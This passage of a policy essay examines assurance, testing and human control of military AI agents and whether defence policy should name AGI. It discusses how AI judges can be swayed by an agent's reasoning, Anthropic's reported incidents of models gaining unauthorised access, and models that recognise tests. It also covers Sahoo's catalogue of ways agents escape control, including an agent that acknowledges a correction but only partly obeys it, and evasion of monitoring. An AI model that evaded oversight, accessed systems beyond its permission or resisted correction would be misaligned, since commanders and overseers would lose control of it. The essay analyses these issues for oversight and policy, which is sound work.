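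If approvals expired too often, the agent would be little use and officers might start renewing them without review. The Army could avoid some renewals by authorising certain changes in advance, such as weekly map updates, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with some changes to medical devices. It could also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give both versions the same sample of live orders. If they produced similar schedules, that would support a quick renewal. A difference would show that accumulated memory had changed the agent's behaviour. Deciding how large a change should trigger new tests is one of the main unsolved problems, according to Richard and colleagues.

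Some doubts will remain, such as how the agent responds to forged supply requests if nobody has tested this. Richard and colleagues want a named owner for this kind of uncertainty, and in the British system the obvious candidate is the senior officer who accepts the risk when a system enters service. Naming an owner does not by itself make the agent safer. It helps if that officer has a written list of what nobody has tested and the budget to fill the gaps. The officer also needs the authority to stop the agent, because without it the role is mainly a way to assign blame afterwards.

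### Inability, safeguards and trust

Narrow claims about convoys do not settle whether a very capable agent could cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates three possible arguments that it would not, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the robber cannot steal it, for example because they are an infant. A control argument is that a safeguard, such as jail, prevents the theft. A trustworthiness argument is that the robber would not steal the diamond even if it were unguarded.

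For the convoy agent, an inability argument would be that the model lacks the skill to break out of the logistics network. A control argument would be that the network is isolated and the checker blocks outgoing messages. A trustworthiness argument would be that the agent would not try to break out even if it could.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes inability arguments as relatively well established and expects early safety cases to rely on them. These arguments stop holding as capability rises, because a later model may be able to do what an earlier one could not. Control arguments should last longer, but they also depend on the system's limited ability, because part of the evidence for them is that a team of human experts tried and failed to defeat the safeguards. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that this evidence is hard to rely on once the system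 is about as capable as the experts. The safety case must then rest on the system's trustworthiness, but Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control.

A defence ministry should expect tests to stop providing firm evidence that a model lacks an ability before evaluators believe the model has it, as happened in METR's evaluations of Anthropic's models. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could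 not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of the general trend and information from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, uses all three arguments. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate several kinds of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

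The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

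The conclusion that risk was low in July is therefore little evidence about the risk from later models. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so progress is weakening the main argument for the July conclusion.

Combining safeguards with trustworthiness is useful only if each would hold if the other failed. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic found both a failure of operational security and problems with the models' alignment. Once the isolation failed, the models' dispositions did not prevent the harm.

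A ministry that buys a model from a supplier has little insight into the model's dispositions, but it can build its own safeguards and test them by attacking them. The main argument that a military agent is safe is therefore likely to rest on control. That argument is easier to make for the convoy agent, which can act only through a handful of commands, than for an agent that coordinates a whole campaign and could cause harm in far more ways.

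### AI judges and formal proof

*Safety Cases* also describes a deference argument, in which people accept that a system is safe because a credible AI adviser says so. In 2024 the paper described AI systems as far from credible enough for important decisions. Anthropic's August report nevertheless includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review could find mistakes in the reasoning, but Claude's approval is weak evidence when the models being assessed include a version of Claude.

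Testers more often use AI as a judge. They give a language model marking criteria and the log of what an agent did, because people cannot read the logs of thousands of long runs. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, AI judges that could gather their own evidence were almost as reliable as human markers on software tasks.

Other studies were less encouraging. In the first benchmark of such judges to include experts' marks, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the criteria without changing their meaning altered the verdicts. Changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, increased false positives by up to 90%. An agent could therefore get a better mark for the same conduct by explaining it convincingly. Richard and colleagues consider AI judges better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification.

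The Army could use a judge to sort the convoy agent's test runs into passes and failures, then have officers check every failure and a random sample of the passes. If the officers found no bad run among 299 randomly chosen passes, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the passes were bad. This result would apply only to similar runs, and only if the officers could recognise a bad schedule themselves.

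An AI agent can also miss evidence when it decides where to search. When Anthropic first looked for unauthorised access by its models, it used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts and scanned about 141,000 of them. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, the search missed a set that contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the missing set while assembling transcripts for METR. It later scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Nobody could have read that many, so the company still needed AI, but it no longer relied on an agent to decide where to look.

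Formal proof avoids much of this problem. Engineers state a property mathematically and prove that the system always has it. An AI model can write the proof, and a much simpler program can check it, so nobody has to trust the model. In one proposed design, engineers verify a policy for the agent's actions before deployment, and a checker then compares each action with the policy. For the convoy agent, they might prove that the checker never approves a truck heavier than the recorded limit of a bridge on its route. If every command passes through the checker, this result holds even after the supplier installs a more capable model.

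The proof would not show that the recorded limit was right. Engineers also could not prove that the agent "keeps the brigade supplied", because someone would first have to define that phrase for every situation, including which unit should go short when there isn't enough fuel. An officer understands the order without such a definition. A formal version might guarantee a minimum delivery to each unit and still produce a plan the commander would reject. People will still have to decide what to prove, even though better AI will make proofs easier to produce.

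### Whether a tight envelope defeats the purpose

A commander could object that all this removes the generality that made the agent worth having. The Army already had a convoy planner and wanted an agent because war produces situations that nobody planned for. In those situations, the agent would fall outside its envelope and have to stop.

Part of the reply is that an envelope limits the agent's job and its permitted actions, but not the abilities it uses within them. Unlike the old planner, a general model can read a badly written message, notice that two reports contradict each other or find a replacement for a broken truck, all within the approved task.

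The envelope can also grow. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo began with safety drivers in a marked-off part of suburban Phoenix with sunny weather and new roads. It then used data from that service to train its cars for more realistic conditions. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. The Army could likewise start with routine deliveries between depots and add harder conditions as the evidence accumulates.

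Waymo spent more than a decade developing its self-driving cars before it opened its driverless service to the public, and it had no enemy trying to attack them. An army can widen an envelope in peacetime through exercises and disaster relief, but it will get most of its evidence about combat only after combat has begun. Much of the objection therefore still applies to wartime use. A commander who is running out of options might reasonably use the agent beyond its envelope, but would at least know that the test results no longer apply.

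## What human control requires and how more capable systems strain it

Military testing assumes that a person can supervise the system, but this assumption is not among the ten claims that Richard and colleagues think testers might support. Armed forces rely on it most where the test evidence is weakest. If nobody can show in advance how a convoy agent will behave in a war, the usual reassurance is that an officer can stop it. That claim needs its own evidence, about the officer as well as the agent.

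### Three standards of human control

The campaign group Article 36, which panel member Richard Moyes co-founded, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence makes such control the aim of British policy and "context-appropriate human involvement" the means of achieving it. This involvement continues throughout a system's life, so the people who design the system, set its limits and choose where to use it can all contribute to control.

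Directive 3000.09, the Department of War's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets the American standard. The policy, last reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A requirement for judgement is easier to satisfy than one for control, because a commander can exercise judgement once and then have no further influence.

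Suppose a commander launches a drone that has no radio link and will circle over ten square kilometres for two hours, attacking any air-defence radar it recognises. If the commander has studied the area and knows what the drone can recognise, the launch probably meets the American standard. It might also meet the British one, since setting the area, duration and type of target can count as involvement. It is harder to call this meaningful human control, because nobody can recall the drone if an ambulance parks beside a radar. A ten-minute flight over open sea would be much easier to justify, but none of the three formulas limits area or time.

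Officials sometimes describe the American rule as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said the directive maintains that a human operator has always been "in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, says the phrase never appeared in the department's policy. The directive also allowed autonomous weapons that passed a demanding senior review or qualified for an exemption, and the 2023 version kept that approach.

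The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and no updated version appears to be public. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a hasty revision that compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee had by then put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the next defence act. That would make it harder for the department to drop the standard on its own.

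Commentators disagree about what most needs fixing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. *Trump’s AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, treats human control as a harder problem that definitions alone cannot solve. The White House memorandum usefully defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition is closer to the idea of control than the directive's wording is, and it applies to all national security AI, including software that only gives advice.

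At the United Nations, government experts have been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, and were due to report to a treaty review conference in late 2026. Their 2025 working text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which roughly combines the British and American terms. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a stricter standard. Its mandate covers only autonomous weapons, whereas much of the military AI now in use recommends targets to people.

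### Four conditions that the standards share

All three standards fail in much the same circumstances. Suppose an officer has to approve or reject each strike that an AI system proposes, and the next target is a vehicle that the system has labelled a missile launcher. The officer needs:

- knowledge of the system and the situation, such as whether the label comes from an old image and how often the system mistakes fuel tankers for launchers
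- the authority to stop the strike, and not just to report a doubt to someone else
- enough time to notice a problem, understand it, decide, and have the decision take effect before the missile leaves
- a real chance to disagree, which requires some information that doesn't come from the system, and a way to refuse that costs little more than approving

An officer needs knowledge to exercise judgement about the vehicle, and authority and time for that judgement to make a difference. The officer also needs the chance to disagree, which is easier to overlook because an officer can seem to have it already. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written justification to a colonel, most officers will approve.

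The panel asked for ways to disagree with the machine, which JSP 936 already partly addresses. Where AI advises an operator, the Ministry of Defence recommends, but does not require, that project teams identify other sources of information and where those came from, to understand how much influence the AI has.

None of these conditions requires live supervision. The commander can satisfy them before launching the radar-hunting drone, provided the situation is unlikely to change in ways that matter during the flight. This is harder to argue when the flight is longer or the drone is less predictable.

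### Command responsibility

Command responsibility is the legal doctrine that makes commanders liable for some crimes by their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The United Kingdom is a party to the statute. The United States is not, but an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita under an earlier form of the doctrine in 1945.

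The doctrine is hard to apply to AI because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software can't commit one. If a system recommends a school as a target and an officer approves it in good faith, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. The commander and the officer still have their own duties. Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A court could therefore ask how well they checked the target, and pointing to the system's recommendation would be a poor answer if other information was available.

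The "should have known" test becomes harder to apply as systems become less predictable. If nobody could have foreseen what an agent would do, its commander has a reasonable defence, which gets stronger the less anyone understands the agent. Giving the commander a written list of what testers did not examine would weaken that defence, because the commander would have accepted those gaps knowingly.

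An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, describes the allies' differing formulas as resting on the same law. Policy statements tend to cover only who is responsible. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Responsibility belongs there, but assigning it does not give the operator more time or information. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike may be answerable for a decision they had no realistic way to make well.

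### Why a supervisor may not be able to supervise

The eighth assumption, as Richard and colleagues describe it, is that the operator has an accurate idea of the system and the awareness, authority and time to intervene before it does something unacceptable. They draw on decades of human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Most of it concerns cockpits, vehicles and control rooms, so applying it to command agents takes some inference, but the findings are fairly consistent.

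More automation usually improves routine performance and lowers workload, but it also leaves people less aware of the situation and less able to recover when the automation fails. Someone who only monitors a system notices failures later than someone doing the work, and then has to work out what is happening before acting. In studies of people supervising remote vehicles, the time available was one of the best predictors of whether they took over successfully, and it often mattered more than experience.

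On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing the British aircrew. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile. According to the Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had the authority to hold fire, but they had little information that could contradict the computer and believed they were under attack.

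Automation bias makes this worse. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which Richard and colleagues cite, found it in experts as well as novices and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. People also pay less attention to a system that rarely fails, which is often sensible, but it means that operators of very reliable systems may be the least ready to respond when one fails.

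The evidence for explanations as a remedy is mixed. Showing operators more of what a system is doing tends to improve their awareness, though some displays add to their mental load. Explanations can also increase over-reliance by making a wrong answer sound plausible. A language model can explain almost anything fluently, so this finding probably matters more for AI agents than for the older systems in the research.

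Agents can also produce more proposals than people can review. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that keeps proposing new tasks for military units as the situation changes. The agent makes more proposals as the fighting intensifies, which leaves officers less time to review each one. If checking a proposal takes three minutes and the agent makes 60 an hour, one officer can check a third of them.

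The approval rate would not reveal the problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and officers approve 980. A reviewer who rejected exactly the 20 wrong ones would have the same approval rate as one who rejected 20 at random and caught, on average, fewer than one error. Richard and colleagues want armed forces to record when operators reject a recommendation and why. A more direct test would be to plant known errors among the real proposals, in exercises at least, and count how many the officers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray feed.

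Richard and colleagues call supervisability the largest gap in the evidence. Nobody has set criteria for how much awareness and time a person needs to supervise an agent, or how much workload they can handle while doing so. Such criteria would depend on the agent behaving consistently enough for people to learn how far to trust it. Until they exist, a promise of human oversight doesn't show that the person present can supervise the agent adequately.

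### Decision support and the gradual loss of a role

According to the Ministry of Defence minutes of Alex Blanchard's talk to the ethics panel, armed forces adopt decision-support systems to organise large volumes of information, which could free analysts from some routine interpretation so they can do harder thinking. He argued that these systems still change the human role in the use of force because they alter how people reach the decision. The risk depends on the operating conditions, what the system lets its users do, and how the organisation arranges control.

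Blanchard holds that an error does harm only when a person believes it and acts on it, which is a good reason to work on the user as well as the model. This view applies most clearly to false alarms. If a system labels a farmer as a fighter, an officer can look at the picture and object. But if the system omits that a building has become a school, the screen may show nothing to object to. The officer would have to know that something was missing, so a button for rejecting recommendations would not help much.

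Participants in the same meeting worried about gradual change in legal and ethical checks, which could easily happen without anyone deciding on it. For example, a headquarters might start by having lawyers review every proposed target with the help of software. The software proves reliable, so the lawyers review only the cases it flags. Later the headquarters employs fewer lawyers, and the new ones have learned the job from the software's summaries. Every step saves time and may reduce errors. In the end a lawyer still signs off, but could no longer do the review without the software and has little basis for disagreeing with it.

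An assessment of any single step would probably miss this, because it would compare the new arrangement only with the previous one. The ministry could instead compare each arrangement with the original, for example by having lawyers review a sample of targets without the software every year. If their performance fell, the ministry would know that the signature had become a weaker check.

### The Minab school strike

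The most serious known test of these conditions came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

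Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported that month.

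If the press accounts are right, the first failure was one of knowledge, because whoever approved the target did not know, or did not take in, that the information about the building was out of date. This kind of failure predates AI. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American intelligence staff relied on maps and databases that did not show its current location. But AI could make such mistakes more likely by presenting old data in a polished form and reducing the number of people who look at the source.

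The ignored warnings would count as a failure of authority or of the chance to disagree. The remedy would depend on who gave the warnings, what they were about and what happened to them. They might have concerned this building or the quality of the data in general. An analyst might have objected and been overruled by an officer, or sent a message that nobody with authority read.

The figure of 1,000 targets in a day doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school. It averages one target every 86 seconds, but many people would have worked in parallel, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Twenty teams sharing the work would have had almost half an hour for each target. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans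 can authenticate, critics warn*). That is a reasonable worry about the general trend, whatever happened at Minab.

The public still doesn't know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether a language model handled any of the information, who approved the strike, or what that person saw. It is too early to call Minab an AI failure or to clear the software. The case does show that having a human decision-maker guarantees little. According to Amodei, a person made the final decision in such strikes, but a person in that position may have had no good way of knowing that the target was a school.

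Directive 3000.09 also may not have covered the most important part of the process. It governs weapon systems, and software that recommends a target for an ordinary missile seems to fall outside it. The duty to verify targets applies whether or not the directive does.

### Whether a more accurate machine still needs a human veto

If human review is this fallible, a sufficiently accurate machine might do better without it. The argument runs as follows:

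1. The purpose of a human veto is to reduce the number of wrong decisions.
2. A veto does this only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce by overriding good recommendations.
3. As the machine improves, it leaves fewer errors to correct and slightly more good recommendations to override by mistake.
4. The reviewer does not improve at the same rate.
5. Beyond some level of accuracy, therefore, the veto makes decisions worse.

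Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A human reviewer catches half the errors but wrongly overrides 2% of the 980 good recommendations. The reviewer fixes 10 errors and introduces about 20 new ones, so the total rises from 20 to about 30.

In general, if e is the machine's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of good recommendations they wrongly override, the veto reduces errors only when

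e × c > (1 − e) × f, or e > f / (c + f)

With the figures above, the reviewer fixes as many errors as they introduce when the machine's error rate is about 3.8%. If the machine were wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewer would help, fixing 50 errors and making 18. At the original error rate, automation bias would, oddly, reduce the harm. A reviewer half as willing to override any output would fix 5 errors and make 10, leaving a total of about 25. That is fewer than with the more active reviewer, but still more than with no reviewer.

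The conclusion follows from the premises, so any objection has to be to a premise. The easiest to reject is that all errors count the same. If the recommendations are air strikes, approving a wrong one may kill a family, while rejecting a good one often means that an enemy vehicle survives another day. In the example, the reviewer prevents 10 wrongful strikes but also blocks about 20 good ones. The veto is worth having if a wrongful strike is more than about twice as bad as a missed one, and most people would surely say that it is. When a ship is defending itself against missiles, a veto can do more harm than good, because wrongly rejecting an interception may sink the ship.

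This objection weakens as the machine improves, but it still has some force when errors are rare. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, the reviewer would on average prevent half a wrongful strike and mistakenly reject 20 correct recommendations. For the review to be worthwhile, a wrongful strike would have to be about 40 times as bad as a missed one. Some people would accept that ratio if the wrongful strike hit a school and the missed target were a single truck.

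Enemy deception can also raise the error rate, say from 2% to 20%. The reviewer would then fix 100 errors per 1,000 recommendations and introduce only 16. If the enemy managed this about one week in ten, the veto would fix roughly as many errors as it introduced over the whole campaign, and it would prevent a great many when they were most concentrated. This requires the reviewer to have a source that the enemy has not corrupted. If the machine and the reviewer rely on the same false radar picture, the reviewer will catch far fewer than half the errors. Nobody can measure the wartime error rate in advance, so a commander who removed the veto would be relying on a peacetime figure.

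A further objection is that someone must be responsible for an attack, however accurate the system is. If an army destroys a family's home by mistake, the family has a claim to an answer from someone who decided on the attack, however rare such mistakes are. Many people also think that a human should decide whether to kill, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Error rates shouldn't change their minds, and I would not expect them to. But this objection supports a veto only if the reviewer can really influence the outcome. A person who signs 60 strikes an hour can be blamed for them but hasn't really decided on them.

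The argument is therefore strong against having a tired officer routinely review every item, but much weaker against human control, because better-designed review can still reduce errors. Suppose a second check flags 100 of the 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and these include 12 of the 20 errors. A reviewer with the same abilities who looked only at those 100 would fix 6 errors and introduce about 2, leaving 16 in total. That is fewer than would remain after reviewing everything or reviewing nothing, and the officer would have ten times as long for each case. The weak point is the check that chooses the cases, since nobody will review the errors it misses.

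### Measuring control while a system operates

Review of individual decisions does not cover an agent that acts for hours between orders. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes treating control over such an agent as something that rises and falls during a mission and that its commander can measure. The paper identifies six ways in which military agents can escape control:

- The agent misreads an instruction, perhaps because an enemy has planted false information that changes what the instruction seems to mean.
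- It accepts a correction but replans in a way that leaves its behaviour almost unchanged.
- It trusts its own evidence over the operator's assessment.
- It takes many small, authorised steps that together do something nobody can undo.
- Its situation drifts away from the operator's picture of it, so that new orders no longer make sense.
- In a group, one compromised agent makes the others defensive, which makes them look suspicious to each other, until nobody can direct the group.

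Sahoo defines a measure for each failure from 0 to 1, where 1 means full control, and the commander gets an alert when the measure falls below a set level.

| What the measure tracks | Alert below |
|---|---|
| Match between what the operator meant and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| How far corrections change the agent's behaviour | 0.6 |
| Match between the agent's beliefs and the operator's | 0.6 |
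| Remaining allowance for irreversible actions | 0.3 |
| How recently the operator confirmed the agent's state | 0.5 |
| Share of the group that responds and follows its orders | 0.7 |

The control score is the minimum of the six:

C = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

An average would hide serious failures. An agent that ignored every correction but did perfectly on the other five measures would average 0.83, and Sahoo's scale treats anything above 0.8 as normal. Its minimum would be zero. The commander monitors more closely when the score is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the agents may take only reversible actions when it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.4 a person has to authorise each action, and below 0.2 the agents stop and go into a safe state. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so the agent can't reason its way around them.

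Sahoo illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target nearby, and three drones treat it as real. The match between their beliefs and the operator's drops to 0.64. That figure becomes the new score, and the commander starts checking more often.

At 28 minutes the commander tells the drones to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. Meanwhile the gap in beliefs has widened, and that measure falls to 0.58. This brings the score to 0.58 too, so all eight drones lose the ability to take irreversible actions. The commander resets the noncompliant drone's beliefs about the target and has it rebuild them from verified sources. The score recovers to 0.71 at 33 minutes and 0.86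 at 45.

Sahoo invented the scenario's events and readings and stipulated its thresholds, which the paper acknowledges need calibrating against real data. The scenario is still useful as a worked example, partly because it exposes some problems with the design. The partly obeyed order did not trigger the restrictions, because Sahoo divides the 40% by a target of 60%, and the result, 0.67, is above the alert level. On this measure alone, a drone that ignored most of an order would have carried on under closer monitoring.

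Sahoo also writes that the score reflected the combined effect of the two failures. It could not have, because the score is a minimum and would have been 0.58 even if the drone had obeyed completely. The allowance for irreversible actions was 0.71 after 33 minutes. Spent allowance does not come back by itself, so a later score of 0.86 implies that the commander granted more, which the scenario does not mention.

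Using the minimum also makes false alarms more likely. If each measure had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm during a mission, there would be a 26% chance of at least one. An enemy could deliberately trigger alarms to force the drones into a restricted mode, an attack Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". The proposed defences include varying the thresholds at random and keeping them secret.

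The commander can also send small test orders to check whether the drones still respond. The drones must not be able to distinguish these from ordinary orders, and this may be hard to ensure with models that recognise tests and are becoming harder to monitor.

The larger omission is that none of the six measures, which mostly describe the agents and their communications, shows whether the commander is exhausted, overloaded or wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay on autonomous weapons and human judgement, opens with a platoon of US Army Rangers twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. A commander in that state might confirm every update on time and understand none of them, and the score would stay high. Yet the score would fall if a drone correctly disagreed with a mistaken commander. Sahoo's framework could alert an officer when an agent stops responding,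 which is valuable, but armed forces would need separate evidence that the officer can supervise the agent.

### What AGI would add

Current systems already strain all four conditions for human control. AGI would make two problems much harder. The first is that no human could check its advice. An officer can check a convoy schedule against the map, but would have as much trouble judging a superhuman campaign plan as the testers who had to evaluate it.

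In the veto calculation, a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad will override both at the same rate, so c equals f and the break-even error rate becomes 50%. The veto would then increase the number of errors for any system that was right more often than not. It could still be justified if one kind of error did more harm than the other, but only in the way that rejecting some strikes at random would be.

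People could still choose the objectives, forbid certain actions, limit the forces available to the system and require plans that leave room to change course. They could also check parts of a plan, such as whether a listed target is a hospital. A second AI system might find flaws in the first one's advice, but it could have the same blind spots, and an officer would have to decide which system to believe. These measures would give people control over the boundaries of the advice, but the officer would still have to take much of its content on trust.

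The other problem is that an armed force may come to rely on a system it can no longer do without. Suppose an agent produces 200 convoy schedules a week, and the brigade has kept only enough transport officers to produce 40. The commander has the authority to switch the agent off, but doing so would leave four convoys in five without a schedule. Even if the commander suspects the agent is making bad decisions, keeping it on may seem safer. The pressure to do so is greater if the enemy uses similar systems, because a headquarters that goes back to human planning may react too slowly to survive.

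This could happen with much less capable systems, and participants in the panel's December meeting described an early form of it. AGI would spread it across many jobs at once. Today a headquarters that loses its logistics software can borrow planners from elsewhere. If one general system did the logistics, intelligence and legal work, there might be nobody to borrow. A supplier that withdrew the system would cause the same crisis.

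An armed force can test for this dependence before it becomes serious by switching the system off without warning during exercises and measuring what the staff can still do. The test becomes more disruptive as reliance grows, so commanders will be more tempted to skip it just as the result becomes more important.

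## The case for and against naming AGI in defence policy now

The panel gave no reason for its sentence on AGI, so the argument below is a reconstruction based on the rest of the December discussion and the evidence about testing and human control. No panel member is on record as making it.

1. AGI may arrive within the life of the policy, or of the equipment that the policy governs.
2. It would defeat methods of assurance and human control that armed forces now rely on.
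3. Replacements for those methods take years to build.
4. Naming the possibility in a policy prompts people to prepare, at little cost.

If all four claims are true, the ministry should name AGI now. The argument makes a fairly strong case for preparing for AGI, but a much weaker one for using the word.

### Whether AGI could arrive in time

Military equipment lasts much longer than policy. The ministry's 2022 policy is four years old and already due for replacement. But a committee chair said at a UK parliamentary hearing that a main battle tank or a fast jet takes decades to procure. Britain, Italy and Japan want their next fighter in service by 2035 and will presumably fly it for decades.

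Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AGI arriving in any one year at only 1%. The chance that it arrives within n years is then 1 − 0.99^n, or about 5% over a five-year policy and 26% over 30 years of a fighter aircraft's service life. At 3% a year, the figures are 14% and 60%. The premise is only that AGI may arrive, which these figures make hard to deny for long-lived equipment.

A more serious objection is that nobody can say what would count as achieving AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects, because the effects depend on how people adopt the technology. They therefore think AGI is of little use to policymakers as a marker. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* adds that the term creates an illusion of agreement.

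Hype has also misled defence departments before. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its projects included a self-driving land vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, but it did not achieve its goal of machine intelligence.

One answer is to describe a capability instead of using the label "AGI". In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked US senators, on behalf of the non-profit research organisation RAND, what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1%. Officials can prepare an answer without agreeing on a definition of AGI. As for hype, DARPA spent heavily on the basis of a forecast, whereas this argument depends only on such a model being possible.

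The vagueness matters more when the premises are combined, because "AGI" has to mean the same thing throughout. If it means a system as good as the median skilled adult, it may well arrive soon, but experts could still check its work, so current methods would not fail in the way the argument needs. If it means a system beyond the best experts, many of those methods probably would fail, but the case for an early arrival is weaker. Switching between the two meanings can easily make the argument sound stronger than it is. The argument can still hold with the more demanding meaning, at least for a fighter that will fly into the 2060s, but the policy would have to state that meaning.

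### Whether the word adds anything to a policy on agents

The AI agents that armed forces are buying now already undermine most of the assumptions behind military testing, so the ministry could fix its testing methods without mentioning AGI. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that the problem is even more basic. It argues that armed forces apply the engineering practices they use for conventional weapons less fully when they build AI for decision support or autonomous weapons. It calls the resulting systems technically inadequate and, in some cases, possibly unlawful. A warning about AGI would not make armed forces apply those practices more fully.

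Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues gave a different diagnosis in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, their response to the ministry's 2022 strategy. They thought existing safety regimes would often be insufficient for modern AI even if people followed them. The two diagnoses call for different remedies, but neither depends on AGI.

Supporters of naming AGI now reply that a remedy for today's agents may later stop working without anyone noticing. Spot checks by transport officers, for example, work only while the officers can recognise a bad schedule, and a policy written for present agents gives nobody a reason to ask when they will no longer be able to. Thinking about a much more capable system makes officials ask how long each safeguard will last.

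That is a good reason to ask the question, but the policy could require an answer for every safeguard without using the term AGI. The premise is also overstated, because some methods would still work. For example, the checker that blocks forbidden commands would still work if the agent could not get around it.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The claim that new methods take years has decent historical support. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, writes that early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam were technically viable well before they were widely used. She blames long testing cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine. The Ministry of Defence took 29 months to turn its 2022 principles into JSP 936. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every 131 days, it grows about a hundredfold in 29 months.

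It is difficult to know what to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves rapidly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Planning for a single forecast does not solve this, because the report, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, finds it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically".

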